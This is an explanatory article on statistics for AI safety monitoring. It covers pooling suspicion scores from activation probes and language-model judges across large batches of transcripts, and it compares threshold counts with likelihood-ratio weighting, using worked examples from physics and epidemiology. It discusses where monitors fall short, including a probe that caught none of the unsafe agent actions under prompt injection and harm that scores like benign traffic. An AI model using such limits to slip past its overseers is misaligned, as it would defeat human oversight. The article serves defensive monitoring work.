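# Pooling safety monitor scores to detect rare harmful events: likelihood ratios and threshold counts

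## The problem: many scores, few harmful events

AI safety monitoring means checking how people use an AI system, and what the system does, while it is running. Developers use it partly because training does not yet make models refuse harmful requests reliably enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study by developers of Google's Gemini models, gives this as the reason for adding separate systems that look for such requests during use. Testing before release also misses some behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now use language models so heavily that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will appear in public use.

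A monitor is a program that gives each transcript (a record of a conversation or of the steps an AI agent took) a score for suspected harm. Some monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally. Others are language model judges, which read the transcript and grade it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists both kinds among the layers of the company's internal system. The score might be a decimal, a rating out of five or a letter grade, but a higher score always means more suspicious.

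The scores arrive in batches. A batch might cover a month of traffic or part of a training run. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across training steps to spot new bad behaviour. Someone has to combine, or pool, perhaps a million scores and decide whether the batch contains any harmful events.

### What a score means

It is usually a mistake to treat a score as a probability and read five out of five as near-certain harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can foresee an unethical act from the innocent-looking steps that lead up to it. Most of the models in it, including GPT-5.4, gave overconfident ratings that bunched at the extremes, while human ratings of the same material were spread roughly evenly.

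To interpret a score, we need to know how often harmful transcripts get it and how often benign ones do. This means learning two distributions, the spread of scores over benign transcripts (the benign distribution) and the spread over harmful ones (the harmful distribution).

To turn scores into alarms, a developer picks a threshold and flags every transcript that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful transcripts flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign transcripts flagged. Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example outscores a random benign one (a tie counts as half). An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

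A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms on 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20%.

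This test was harsh because Gao ran every case ten times and counted a case as a false alarm if any of its safe runs raised an alarm. It also had only 38 unsafe cases, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance. Monitors in the same study did better on two other tasks, though neither task was detecting harm itself. At the 5% setting, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs in one task and 72% of the requests that a model later refused in the other. Still, the harsh test's result shows how far a single error rate can differ from its intended value.

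### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the error rates are known exactly, and are good. Most alarms can still be false, because there are so many more benign transcripts to make mistakes on. What matters is the base rate (or prevalence), the share of the batch that is truly harmful. If e is the base rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (e × true-positive rate) / (e × true-positive rate + (1 − e) × false-positive rate)

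The classic example comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. A detector that flags all 20, along with 1 in every 1,000 benign records, would also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000, or ten false alarms a day.

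The true-positive rate matters much less than the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches only 70% of the break-in records still produces alarms that are real 58% of the time. Axelsson worried that the person receiving the alarms would soon learn to ignore them if they were nearly always wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to language model monitors. *PreAct-Bench* includes an example with a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of real user queries that are malicious. At that rate, if a monitor classified 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones correctly, 44% of its alarms would be real. The base rate for misbehaviour by the models themselves is probably lower than 8%. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand,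 and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

### A running example

In an invented example, a monitor sorts a batch of one million transcripts into four grades, from A (low suspicion) to D (high). The batch contains 200 harmful transcripts, a base rate of 0.02%.

| Grade | Share of benign transcripts | Share of harmful transcripts | Benign transcripts in the batch (rounded) | Harmful transcripts in the batch |
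|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low) | 98.9% | 20% | 988,800 | 40 |
| B | 1% | 30% | 10,000 | 60 |
| C | 0.09% | 30% | 900 | 60 |
| D (high) | 0.01% | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 999,800 | 200 |

The numbers are made up, and the later calculations use them. The counts are averages, so those in a real batch would vary by chance. Of the 140 transcripts that get a D, 100 are benign, even though the monitor is decent (its AUROC is about 0.90) and gives a D to only one benign transcript in 10,000.

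The total number of Ds can still be strong evidence that *something* in the batch is harmful, even though any given D is more likely to be benign. An entirely benign batch would have about 100 Ds, and chance would typically move that number by about 10 either way, so a count of 140 would be very surprising. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes evidence of this kind, which is spread over many cases and very weak in each, but substantial when it accumulates.

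### Three questions about one batch

Pooling can serve three separate purposes: detecting whether a batch contains any harm, estimating how much it contains, and identifying which transcripts are harmful.

Some of these questions can be answered when others can't. *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* (Cai, Jin and Low, 2007) mentions a survey that watches stars for occultations, moments when an object passes in front of a star. Astronomers have trouble telling whether a particular star was blocked at a particular time, but they can estimate what fraction of their observations were occultations. The paper proves that, for large collections of bell-curve data, whenever a rare signal can be detected, its share can also be estimated. Identifying which individual cases contain the signal requires a stronger signal.

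Why not find the best statistic and use it for everything? Because the questions need different information.

A reviewer with limited time needs only the order of the grades to decide which transcripts to read. They would read the Ds first, then the Cs, whether a D is twice as suspicious as a C or fifty times. An analyst deciding whether the batch contains any harm may want to add up evidence from several grades, which makes the relative weights very important. If the Bs count for too much, random variation among 10,000 benign Bs can hide the 40 extra Ds.

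Estimating how much harm there is also requires the distribution of scores among harmful transcripts. Forty extra Ds imply 200 harmful transcripts if a fifth of harmful transcripts get a D, 400 if a tenth do, and 80 if half do. The evidence that *some* harm is present is the same in all three cases, because it depends on how unusual 140 Ds would be in benign traffic.

Cai and colleagues show that if the signal can be arbitrarily faint, the data can support a lower bound on its share but never a useful upper bound. Pooled monitor scores therefore cannot rule out harmful transcripts that have the same distribution of scores as benign ones, however large the batch.

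### The mixture model

Statisticians usually set up the problem as a mixture. A share e of the scores comes from the harmful distribution and the remaining 1 − e comes from the benign one, so for any grade

share of the batch with that grade = (1 − e) × benign share + e × harmful share

In the running example e is 0.0002, so the formula for grade D gives 0.9998 × 0.01% + 0.0002 × 20%, or about 0.014%, which is the 140 Ds in a million. The hypothesis "no harm in the batch" means that e is zero, and "some harm" means that e is above zero. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) treats this model for any pair of distributions, so the scores need not follow a bell curve. The basic version assumes that scores are independent, which is doubtful if one user sends fifty harmful requests in an evening.

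A pooled test is a rule for choosing between the two hypotheses. Its false-alarm probability is the chance that it raises an alarm on a batch with no harm, and its power is the chance that it raises an alarm on a batch with a specified amount of harm. Both describe the verdict on a whole batch, whereas the false-positive and true-positive rates describe single transcripts. For example, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 10,000 of a million benign transcripts, but the pooled test raises a false alarm only if those flags trigger an alarm for the whole batch.

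For example, suppose a team raises the alarm whenever a batch has 118 or more Ds. A batch of only benign traffic reaches that count about 4% of the time, so testing one clean batch a month would produce a false alarm roughly once every two years. If the batch contains 200 harmful transcripts, the count reaches 118 about 97% of the time. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the test less likely to detect harmful transcripts.

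Pooling can work even when the harmful scores are not extreme. Donoho and Jin simulated batches of a million scores drawn from a bell curve. In some batches, one score in a thousand came instead from a curve shifted up by two standard deviations. About 23,000 ordinary scores also lie more than two standard deviations above the ordinary mean, so the shifted scores cannot be reliably picked out one by one. Yet over 100 repetitions, the pooled statistic they used clearly separated the batches with shifted scores from those without.

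### Counting or weighing

One way to pool the scores is a threshold count, which compares the number of scores above a fixed threshold with the number expected from benign traffic. Donoho and Jin retell a story from the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is thrilled that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Counting is appealing because the analyst needs to know only the false-positive rate at one threshold, not what harmful transcripts look like.

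The other candidate is the mixture likelihood ratio, which compares the hypothesis that a small share of the batch is harmful with the hypothesis that none of it is. It weighs every score by how many times more probable that score is for a harmful transcript than for a benign one. A count discards some of this information. If the threshold admits only Ds, the 60 harmful Cs are not counted, and if it also admits Cs, a C counts as much as a D. Cai and colleagues note that when the analyst knows both score distributions and the harmful share e, the likelihood ratio test is optimal, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm probability has more power.

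Developers rarely know all that. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi, 2026) describes the usual position as having plenty of examples of good behaviour but only a handful of bad ones, which gives little evidence of how harmful transcripts score. This seems to favour counting, although the count also depends on an estimate. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave nearly twice that.

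## Counting scores above a threshold

A threshold count raises an alarm when too many transcripts in a batch score above the threshold. The analyst needs the false-positive rate to decide how many is too many. Suppose for now that the analyst knows this rate exactly, although in practice it is an estimate.

Other fields that look for rare things use the same test. Particle physicists call it a counting experiment. Public health programmes use it to decide whether an infection is still common. For example, *Assessment of the required performance*, a study of diagnostic tests for parasitic worms, compares the number of positive tests in a survey with a cutoff that allows for false positives.

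### The test step by step

In a batch with no harm, each of the N transcripts has the same small chance f (the false-positive rate) of crossing the threshold. If the transcripts are independent, the number that cross follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability f. Its average is N × f and its standard deviation is √(N × f × (1 − f)).

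When f is small, 1 − f is almost 1, and the binomial is nearly identical to the Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so the number of Ds in a clean batch, about 100 on average, typically varies by about 10.

The analyst then decides how many false alarms are tolerable and finds the smallest count that benign traffic reaches no more often than that. Punzi, in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, lays out the same steps for physics: the false-alarm probability determines the minimum count, which in turn determines the power. The cutoff of 118 Ds from earlier is one option, and stricter cutoffs miss more:

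| Chance of a false alarm on a clean batch | Ds needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm with 200 harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% | 118 | 97% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 133 | 73% |
| At most 3 in 10 million | 155 | 11% |

The last row is five standard deviations, which physicists usually require before announcing a discovery. A monitoring team can accept much weaker evidence if a false alarm only means spending some time reading.

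### The size of the signal

It would be useful to compare thresholds without working out a table like this for each one. Suppose the batch contains h harmful transcripts and the true-positive rate is t. The harmful transcripts then add about h × t to the count. Dividing by the random variation expected without them gives the signal in standard deviations:

signal = (h × t) / √(N × f) = harmful transcripts flagged / √(benign transcripts flagged)

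Physicists write this as s/√b. Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, derive it by replacing the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which works well when b is large and s is much smaller than b. They also give a more accurate formula, √(2 × ((s + b) × ln(1 + s/b) − s)). The running example allows three thresholds:

| Grades counted | Benign flagged (b) | Harmful flagged (s) | s/√b | More accurate formula |
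|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| C and D | 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| B, C and D | 11,000 | 160 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Counting only Ds works best, even though it misses 80% of the harmful transcripts. Including the Bs more than halves the signal, because the number of benign Bs varies so much by chance.

The two formulas differ a little because Poisson counts reach high values more often than a bell curve predicts. Benign traffic produces 140 or more Ds about once in 11,000 batches, while a bell curve would put a result at least four standard deviations above the mean at once in 32,000. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (2020) calls s/√b "cruder" and recommends the exact Poisson probabilities instead. A computer finds these instantly, so there is little reason not to use them for the final verdict on a batch. s/√b is still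 useful for seeing what affects the strength of the signal.

### Where to put the threshold

Since h is the base rate e times N, the signal can also be written as

signal = (e × √N) × (t / √f)

The first part depends on the batch and the second on the threshold. In the running example, the first part is 0.0002 × 1,000, or 0.2. For the signal to reach 3, the second part must be at least 15. It is 20 when only Ds are counted, just under 16 when Cs and Ds are counted, and less than 8 when Bs are counted too.

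When harm is rare, therefore, only a high threshold, with its tiny false-positive rate, gives a large enough signal. If harm were ten times as common, even the lowest of the three thresholds would give a signal of 15, and the choice of threshold would hardly matter. A bigger batch also helps, but slowly. If harm becomes half as common, the analyst needs four times as many transcripts to get the same signal.

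Raising the threshold improves s/√b if the share of flagged harmful transcripts that remain is larger than the square root of the share of flagged benign ones that remain. Going from "C and D" to "D" keeps 40% of the harmful transcripts and 10% of the benign ones. The square root of 10% is about 32%, so s/√b improves. It would have fallen if only 30% of the harmful transcripts had remained.

If the threshold is raised too far, too few harmful transcripts remain above it for s/√b to be a good guide. Suppose the monitor had an extra grade, D+, which on average went to one benign and five harmful transcripts in a batch with 200 harmful ones. With false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000, an alarm would require six D+ grades, and the batch would reach six only 55% of the time. Counting all the Ds would catch the same batch 73% of the time, even though s/√b is lower for all Ds (4.0) than for D+ alone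 (5.0).

Punzi has a more extreme case. By s/√b, a search that expects 0.1 signal events and 0.00001 background events beats one that expects ten signal events and one background event, although the former would find nothing about 90% of the time. He suggests choosing the threshold with the highest value of

t / (a/2 + √b)

where a is the number of standard deviations needed for an alarm. The extra a/2 stops the value from shooting up as b approaches zero. With a set to 3, the formula gives 0.017 for Ds, 0.015 for Cs and Ds, and 0.010 for D+, so it correctly favours the Ds. It also doesn't require a guess at how much harm the batch contains.

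Teams often set the threshold according to how much their reviewers have time to read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10, assumes that a developer has a fixed limit on false positives and wants to catch as much misuse as possible within it. This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read, but it may not give the best threshold for a pooled test. A team with time to read 1,200 transcripts could read all the Cs and Ds and still base its alarm on the number of Ds alone.

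### Trying several thresholds

Trying every threshold and reporting the most alarming result increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of the three counts has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a clean batch, the chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm is about 13%. A monitor with decimal scores allows far more than three thresholds, which raises that chance further.

In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) complained that cancer researchers often made this mistake. They split patients into two groups at every possible level of a tumour marker, tested each split for a difference in outcomes, and reported the split with the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the marker had no bearing on the outcome). According to Altman, this produces false positives about 40% of the time instead of 5%, and a reported p-value of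 0.002 should be corrected to about 0.05. In one breast cancer study, correction raised a marker's p-value from 0.0028 to 0.06.

The simplest fix is to choose the threshold before looking at the batch. *Machine-learning discovery potential for a heavy Higgs boson* (2026) tries every window of classifier scores and keeps the best, but it uses expected counts because it is planning a search at a future collider, so chance excesses in real data cannot affect the choice. Alvestad, Fomin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Cuts in Small Signal Scenarios*, chose their cutoffs on one set of simulated collisions and measured performance on another. An analyst who scans every threshold on the batch itself needs a test that accounts for the search.

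### What a count of zero shows

If the monitor flags a share r of transcripts in the long run, the chance that none of n transcripts crosses the threshold is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so after zero flags in n transcripts, the analyst can be 95% confident that the long-run flag rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

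The rule limits the rate of *flags*. To limit the rate of harm, the analyst has to divide by the true-positive rate:

upper limit on the harmful share = 3 / (n × true-positive rate)

Take a batch of 5,000 transcripts with no Ds. The flagged rate is below 0.06%, or three transcripts in 5,000. But only a fifth of harmful transcripts get a D, so the batch could easily contain 15 of them. If only 2% of harmful transcripts got a D, it could contain 150. (In a batch of a million, zero Ds would suggest a broken monitor, because benign traffic alone should produce about 100.)

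*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) does this calculation for language models that scan transcripts of AI agents for signs of a faulty test. It assumes that a person checks every flag and removes the false positives. Showing that fewer than 5% of transcripts have a flaw then requires scanning more than 59 transcripts with no confirmed flaws if the scanner is perfect, or more than 119 if it catches half the flaws.

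Measured against human reviewers, the best of Mohl and colleagues' actual scanners caught 93% of one kind of flaw, and the worst caught 17% of another. A 17% rate would raise the requirement to about 350 transcripts, but that figure is uncertain because the rate's confidence interval ran from 0% to 46%. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to measure each scanner's true-positive rate well and struggled to find them. This rate is harder to measure for rarer harms, and it is needed to infer from an absence of flags that there is little harm.

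In a larger example, OpenAI monitored its own coding agents for five months, across tens of millions of trajectories, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, according to IT Brief UK. With ten million trajectories, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below 3 in 10 million. The rate of the behaviour itself could be much higher if the monitor usually misses it. OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it only tests the monitor on behaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice.

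More transcripts alone won't remove this uncertainty. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving a population free of infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. A developer may be able to run a monitor on every transcript, but the monitor will still be imperfect.

A similar argument works for counts above zero. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm infection, calculates the largest number of positive tests that still leaves 99% confidence that the disease is rarer than some target. By its formula, an analyst who saw up to 169 Ds in the running example could be 99% confident that the batch contained fewer than 500 harmful transcripts. This again assumes that a fifth of harmful transcripts get a D.

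### Why use a count, and what it loses

A count needs only the false-positive rate at one threshold, so a wrong guess about how harmful transcripts score cannot create extra false alarms. At worst, the analyst chooses a poor threshold and misses harmful events. *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection* (2024), a physics paper on searching for unknown particles, notes that the statistical interpretation of a simple count is also simple.

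A team that gets an alarm from 140 Ds can also check the count by reading all 140. If about 40 turn out to be harmful, the team has actual cases to act on and no longer needs the statistical argument. If none are harmful, something else caused the excess. For example, Mohl and colleagues ran their scanners on a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an AI agent. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, wrongly flagged the customer's ordinary replies as leaked answers. A count would have shown a large excess of flags, but finding the cause would have required reading the transcripts.

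Counting scores above a threshold discards information. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, acknowledges that cutting a measurement into categories avoids strong assumptions about how it relates to risk. But it warns that doing so loses information, and that the loss is greatest with only two categories, which is the number a threshold creates.

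How much a count loses by ignoring the exact scores varies. Alvestad and colleagues compared a count of high-scoring particle collisions with a fit to the whole distribution of scores, for ten versions of a hypothetical signal. With their neural network classifier, the fit gave higher statistical significance in eight of the ten (18.5 standard deviations against 16.7 in one case). The count did better in the other two, including a faint signal where it gave 2.1 against the fit's 1.5. The fit used a model of signal scores that came from a different version of the signal. It also had to estimate the amount of background, which the count treated as known.

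In the running example, the lost information is mostly in the Cs. On their own, 60 harmful Cs among 900 benign ones give a signal of 2.0 standard deviations, which is modest evidence. But counting each C the same as a D lowers the signal from 4.0 to 3.2, so a C should count for something, but less than a D.

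## Pooling by likelihood ratio

A C should count for less than a D, and the likelihood ratio (L) determines how much less. L is the share of harmful transcripts that get a grade divided by the share of benign transcripts that get it. In the running example, a fifth of harmful transcripts get a D, compared with 1 in 10,000 benign ones, so L is 2,000 for a D. It is 333 for a C, 30 for a B and 0.2 for an A. A real team would have to estimate these numbers from its monitor's scores, but suppose for now that the analyst knows them exactly.

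### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A likelihood ratio test chooses between two hypotheses that each give an exact probability for every possible set of data. The analyst calculates how many times more probable the actual data are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and raises an alarm if this ratio is above a cutoff. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm probability has more power, meaning a higher probability of raising an alarm when the second hypothesis is true. This result is called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

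In the proof, a test is a list of all the batches that would trigger an alarm. Adding a batch to the list raises the false-alarm probability by the chance that benign traffic would produce that batch, and raises the power by the chance that traffic with harm in it would produce it. To get the most power for a fixed false-alarm probability, the analyst should start with the batches that add the most power per unit of false-alarm probability, which are the ones with the highest likelihood ratios.

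The lemma provides a benchmark for other tests. In *Parametrized classifiers for optimal EFT sensitivity*, Chen, Glioti and colleagues (2020) built a simplified particle physics problem in which they knew the true likelihood ratio. They could therefore compare a neural network's test with the best possible one, and they concluded that the network was nearly optimal.

But "some of this batch is harmful" covers any amount of harm with any distribution of scores, so it isn't an exact hypothesis. *A Comprehensive Search for Dark Matter Annihilation in Dwarf Galaxies* (2014) points out that a test with high power against one alternative may have little against another. To use the lemma, the analyst has to choose a specific alternative.

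### The mixture statistic

The mixture model becomes exact once the analyst fixes the harmful share e and the harmful distribution. Each transcript then contributes a factor: its grade's share under the mixture formula, (1 − e) × benign share + e × harmful share, divided by the benign share. This factor simplifies to

1 + e × (L − 1)

If the transcripts are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole batch is the product of a million of these factors. It is easier to add their (natural) logarithms, which puts batches in the same order. The result is the mixture statistic:

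sum over all transcripts of log(1 + e × (L − 1))

Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015), in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, use this as a benchmark for tests that have to manage without knowing e or the harmful distribution. In the running example, where e is 0.0002, the numbers are:

| Grade | L | 1 + e × (L − 1) | Logarithm (the grade's weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.99984 | −0.00016 |
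| B | 30 | 1.006 | 0.006 |
| C | 333 | 1.066 | 0.064 |
| D | 2,000 | 1.400 | 0.336 |

A single D multiplies the batch's likelihood ratio by only 1.4. A single A hardly changes it, but there are almost a million As, and together they subtract about 158 from the log likelihood ratio. The log likelihood ratio averages about −8 for a clean batch and +9 for a batch with 200 harmful transcripts. In clean batches, it typically differs from its average by about 4 due to chance.

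When e × L is much smaller than 1, each weight is close to e × (L − 1), because the logarithm of 1 + x is almost equal to x for small x. Since e multiplies every weight equally, the analyst can drop it and use L − 1. With these weights, a D counts about as much as six Cs or 67 Bs.

*A Comprehensive Search for Dark Matter Annihilation in Dwarf Galaxies* also derives these weights, without using the lemma. It describes a search for gamma rays from 20 small galaxies. Each detected photon gets a weight, and the test statistic is the sum of the weights. The weights that give the largest signal in standard deviations are the expected signal divided by the expected background for photons of that kind. A threshold count is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. *Dark Matter Constraints from a Joint Analysis of Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxy Observations* (2017) applied the method to data from the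 VERITAS telescopes, with weights based on each photon's energy, its direction and the galaxy it seemed to come from.

The logarithm still matters for rare, extreme scores. The D+ grade went, on average, to one benign and five harmful transcripts. Its L is 25,000, so e × L is 5, which is not small. With the simple weights, one D+ would count as much as 14 ordinary Ds, so a single benign transcript that happened to get a D+ could noticeably raise the total. The logarithm reduces that weight to about six Ds.

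### How much weighing gains

With the best weights, the signals from separate grades combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

signal² = sum over grades of (harmful transcripts)² / (benign transcripts)

*Testing Real WIMPs with CTAO* (Baumgart, Bottaro et al., 2025) uses the same formula, with energy ranges instead of grades, to forecast what a future gamma-ray observatory could detect. In the running example, the Ds alone give a signal of 4.0 standard deviations, the Cs 2.0 and the Bs 0.6, and the As add almost nothing. The combined signal is √(16 + 4 + 0.36), or about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 for the best count.

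The team would need about 27% more transcripts for the count of Ds to match the mixture statistic. If the team allows a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 1,000, the count catches the batch with 200 harmful transcripts 73% of the time. The mixture statistic catches it about 87% of the time, which means about half as many misses. At the physicists' standard of 3 false alarms in 10 million, the count catches the batch 11% of the time and the mixture statistic about 25%.

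The gain is limited because most of the evidence comes from the Ds, which supply 16 of the 20.4 units under the square root. Weighing helps more when the harmful transcripts are spread over middling grades. Suppose the 200 harmful transcripts got 14 Ds, 42 Cs, 140 Bs and 4 As. The Ds, Cs and Bs would then each give a signal of 1.4, or 2.4 when combined. The best count would include all three grades and give a signal of only 1.9, so counting would need about two thirds more transcripts to match weighing.

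### The mistake of adding up log L

Adding up log L across transcripts tests the wrong hypothesis. The sum is the mixture statistic with e set to 1, so it gives the Neyman-Pearson test of "every transcript in this batch is harmful" against "none is".

In the running example, log L is −1.6 for an A, 3.4 for a B, 5.8 for a C and 7.6 for a D. The total for a clean batch is about −1.54 million, and 200 harmful transcripts raise it by only about 1,100, so an analyst who waited for a positive total would never raise an alarm. Comparing the total with its average for clean batches works better. However, the total's standard deviation is about 550, so the signal is only 2.0 standard deviations, half what the analyst would get by counting Ds.

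Taking logarithms makes the weights too similar. Compared with an A, a D adds 9.2 to the total and a B adds 5.0, so two Bs outweigh a D. The number of benign Bs typically varies by about 100, which changes the total by about 500 and hides most of the harm.

Ligo and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. When a whole sample comes from one distribution or the other, the average of log L (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) limits how fast the chance of an error falls as the sample grows. They proved that for rare, weak signals, how fast it falls depends instead on the average of (L − 1)² over benign examples, called the chi-squared divergence. In the running example this average is 508, and the Ds contribute about 400 of that. Multiplying 508 by N × e² gives 20.3, the square of the 4.5 standard deviations above.

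They also describe a limit on every test, however good the monitor. A batch drawn from traffic with a harmful share e might by chance contain no harmful transcripts, leaving nothing to detect. If batches contain three harmful transcripts on average, about 5% will contain none.

### Guessing the harmful share

The mixture statistic requires a value for e, which is usually one of the things the team wants to find out. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that the likelihood ratio test therefore doesn't solve the problem of detecting an unknown amount of harm. How much does a bad guess cost? In the running example, the true share is 0.02%:

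| Guessed harmful share | Number of Bs worth one D | Signal in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (correct) | 57 | 4.5 |
| 0.2% | 28 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 8 | 3.5 |
| 100% (adding up log L) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Guessing e ten times too high does little harm, but guessing it a hundred times too high makes the test worse than counting Ds. Guessing too low does almost no harm here, because the weights get closer to L − 1. The simplest solution is therefore to use L − 1 as the weight and not guess e. *A Comprehensive Search for Dark Matter Annihilation in Dwarf Galaxies* points out that these weights are the best against any sufficiently weak signal. They are less suitable when a few scores have a very large L, as with the D+ grade.

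Another option is to try every value of e and keep the one that makes the data most probable. Astronomers do this at IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. *Time-Dependent Point Source Search Methods in High Energy Neutrino Astronomy* (2009) describes how the analyst models the detected events as a mixture of signal and background, finds the number of signal events that fits best, and compares that fit with one that has no signal events. *Astrophysical Sensitivity Projections for the IceCube Upgrade* (2026) still calls this a standard approach, and also fits a second unknown that describes the signal itself.

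Maximising the likelihood ratio makes clean batches look more suspicious, because assuming a small amount of harm often fits random variation slightly better than assuming none. The analyst has to allow for this when setting the cutoff. If e is the only unknown and harm is rare, the test loses little power, since the weights hardly depend on e. Letting the harmful distribution vary as well is riskier. Ligo and colleagues note that in the standard bell-curve problem, the maximised statistic grows without limit on clean data as the sample gets larger.

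When both the share and the strength of the signal are unknown, the analyst can also calculate the batch's likelihood ratio (before taking logarithms) for many possible values of both and average the results. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) studies this method.

If the benign distribution is right, the likelihood ratio of a clean batch has an average of exactly 1 for any e, and so does a weighted average of such ratios. The chance that this weighted average exceeds 1,000 on a clean batch is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This makes 1,000 a safe cutoff that requires no simulation, but it is cautious. In the running example, even with the correct e, it would catch the 200 harmful transcripts about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for an exact cutoff.

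### Guessing how harmful transcripts score

The weights also depend on the harmful distribution, which a team usually knows less about than the benign one. As with a count, a wrong guess about the harmful distribution can weaken the test but can't cause extra false alarms, as long as the analyst sets the cutoff using the correct benign distribution.

Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that only 5% of harmful transcripts get a D, 15% a C and 60% a B. The resulting weights give Bs too much importance, and the signal drops from 4.5 to 3.6, which is worse than counting only Ds.

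The same wrong belief would also weaken counting. An analyst who held it and counted would have chosen the lowest threshold, which includes all the Bs, and got a signal of only 1.5. Weighing limits the damage here because it still gives the Ds more importance than the Bs. Counting does better only if the team picks a high threshold regardless of what it believes about harmful transcripts.

### Fits and cuts in particle physics

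Particle physicists face the same choice. They train a classifier to score collisions, then either count those that score above a threshold (a "cut") or compare all the scores with the distributions expected for signal and background (a "fit"). A maximum-likelihood fit is a version of the mixture likelihood ratio.

Alvestad and colleagues made the comparison closest to monitoring, applying both a cut and a fit to the same classifier's output. With a neural network, the fit did better for eight of their ten signals. With decision trees, it did better for only six, tied for one and did worse for three. Even for the signal that the decision trees had trained on, the fit was only slightly better, with 15.7 standard deviations against 15.5 for the cut.

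Both classifiers were trained on one version of the signal, so the fit used the wrong signal distribution for the other nine. It tended to count some of the signal as background. For one version, in which 13% of the collisions were signal, it estimated between 9% and 10%. Alvestad and colleagues see this as an advantage in a search for something new, because the fit tends to underestimate the signal. That would be a disadvantage for a safety team that wants to show there is little harm.

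Most of these signals also made up a far larger share of the data than harmful events do in a typical batch. In the three versions where less than 1% of collisions were signal, neither method was consistently better, and neither exceeded 2.2 standard deviations.

Benato, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties*, report a larger gain. They used simulated collisions to measure how often a Higgs boson decays into two tau particles. The signal made up about 0.1% of all collisions and 0.4% of those in the most informative group. A binned analysis sorted collisions by a classifier's output and fitted the number in each bin, while an unbinned analysis used a separate likelihood ratio for every collision. With the true signal strength set to 1, the uncertainty was ±0.21 for the binned fit and ±0.17, about 20%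 smaller, for the unbinned fit. The binned fit could exclude a signal of zero at 3.6 standard deviations, and the unbinned fit at 4.8.

We shouldn't expect the same improvement from weighing monitor scores. The binned fit was already a kind of weighing, since it treated each bin separately. It used only one number per collision, while the unbinned fit used all 28 measured features. Much of the benefit seems to have come from using these features to correct for detector calibration errors. For example, uncertainty about the energy of particle jets shifted the binned result by 11.5%, but the unbinned one by only 4%. Benato and colleagues also tried narrower bins and got similar results, so bin width was probably not the main problem.

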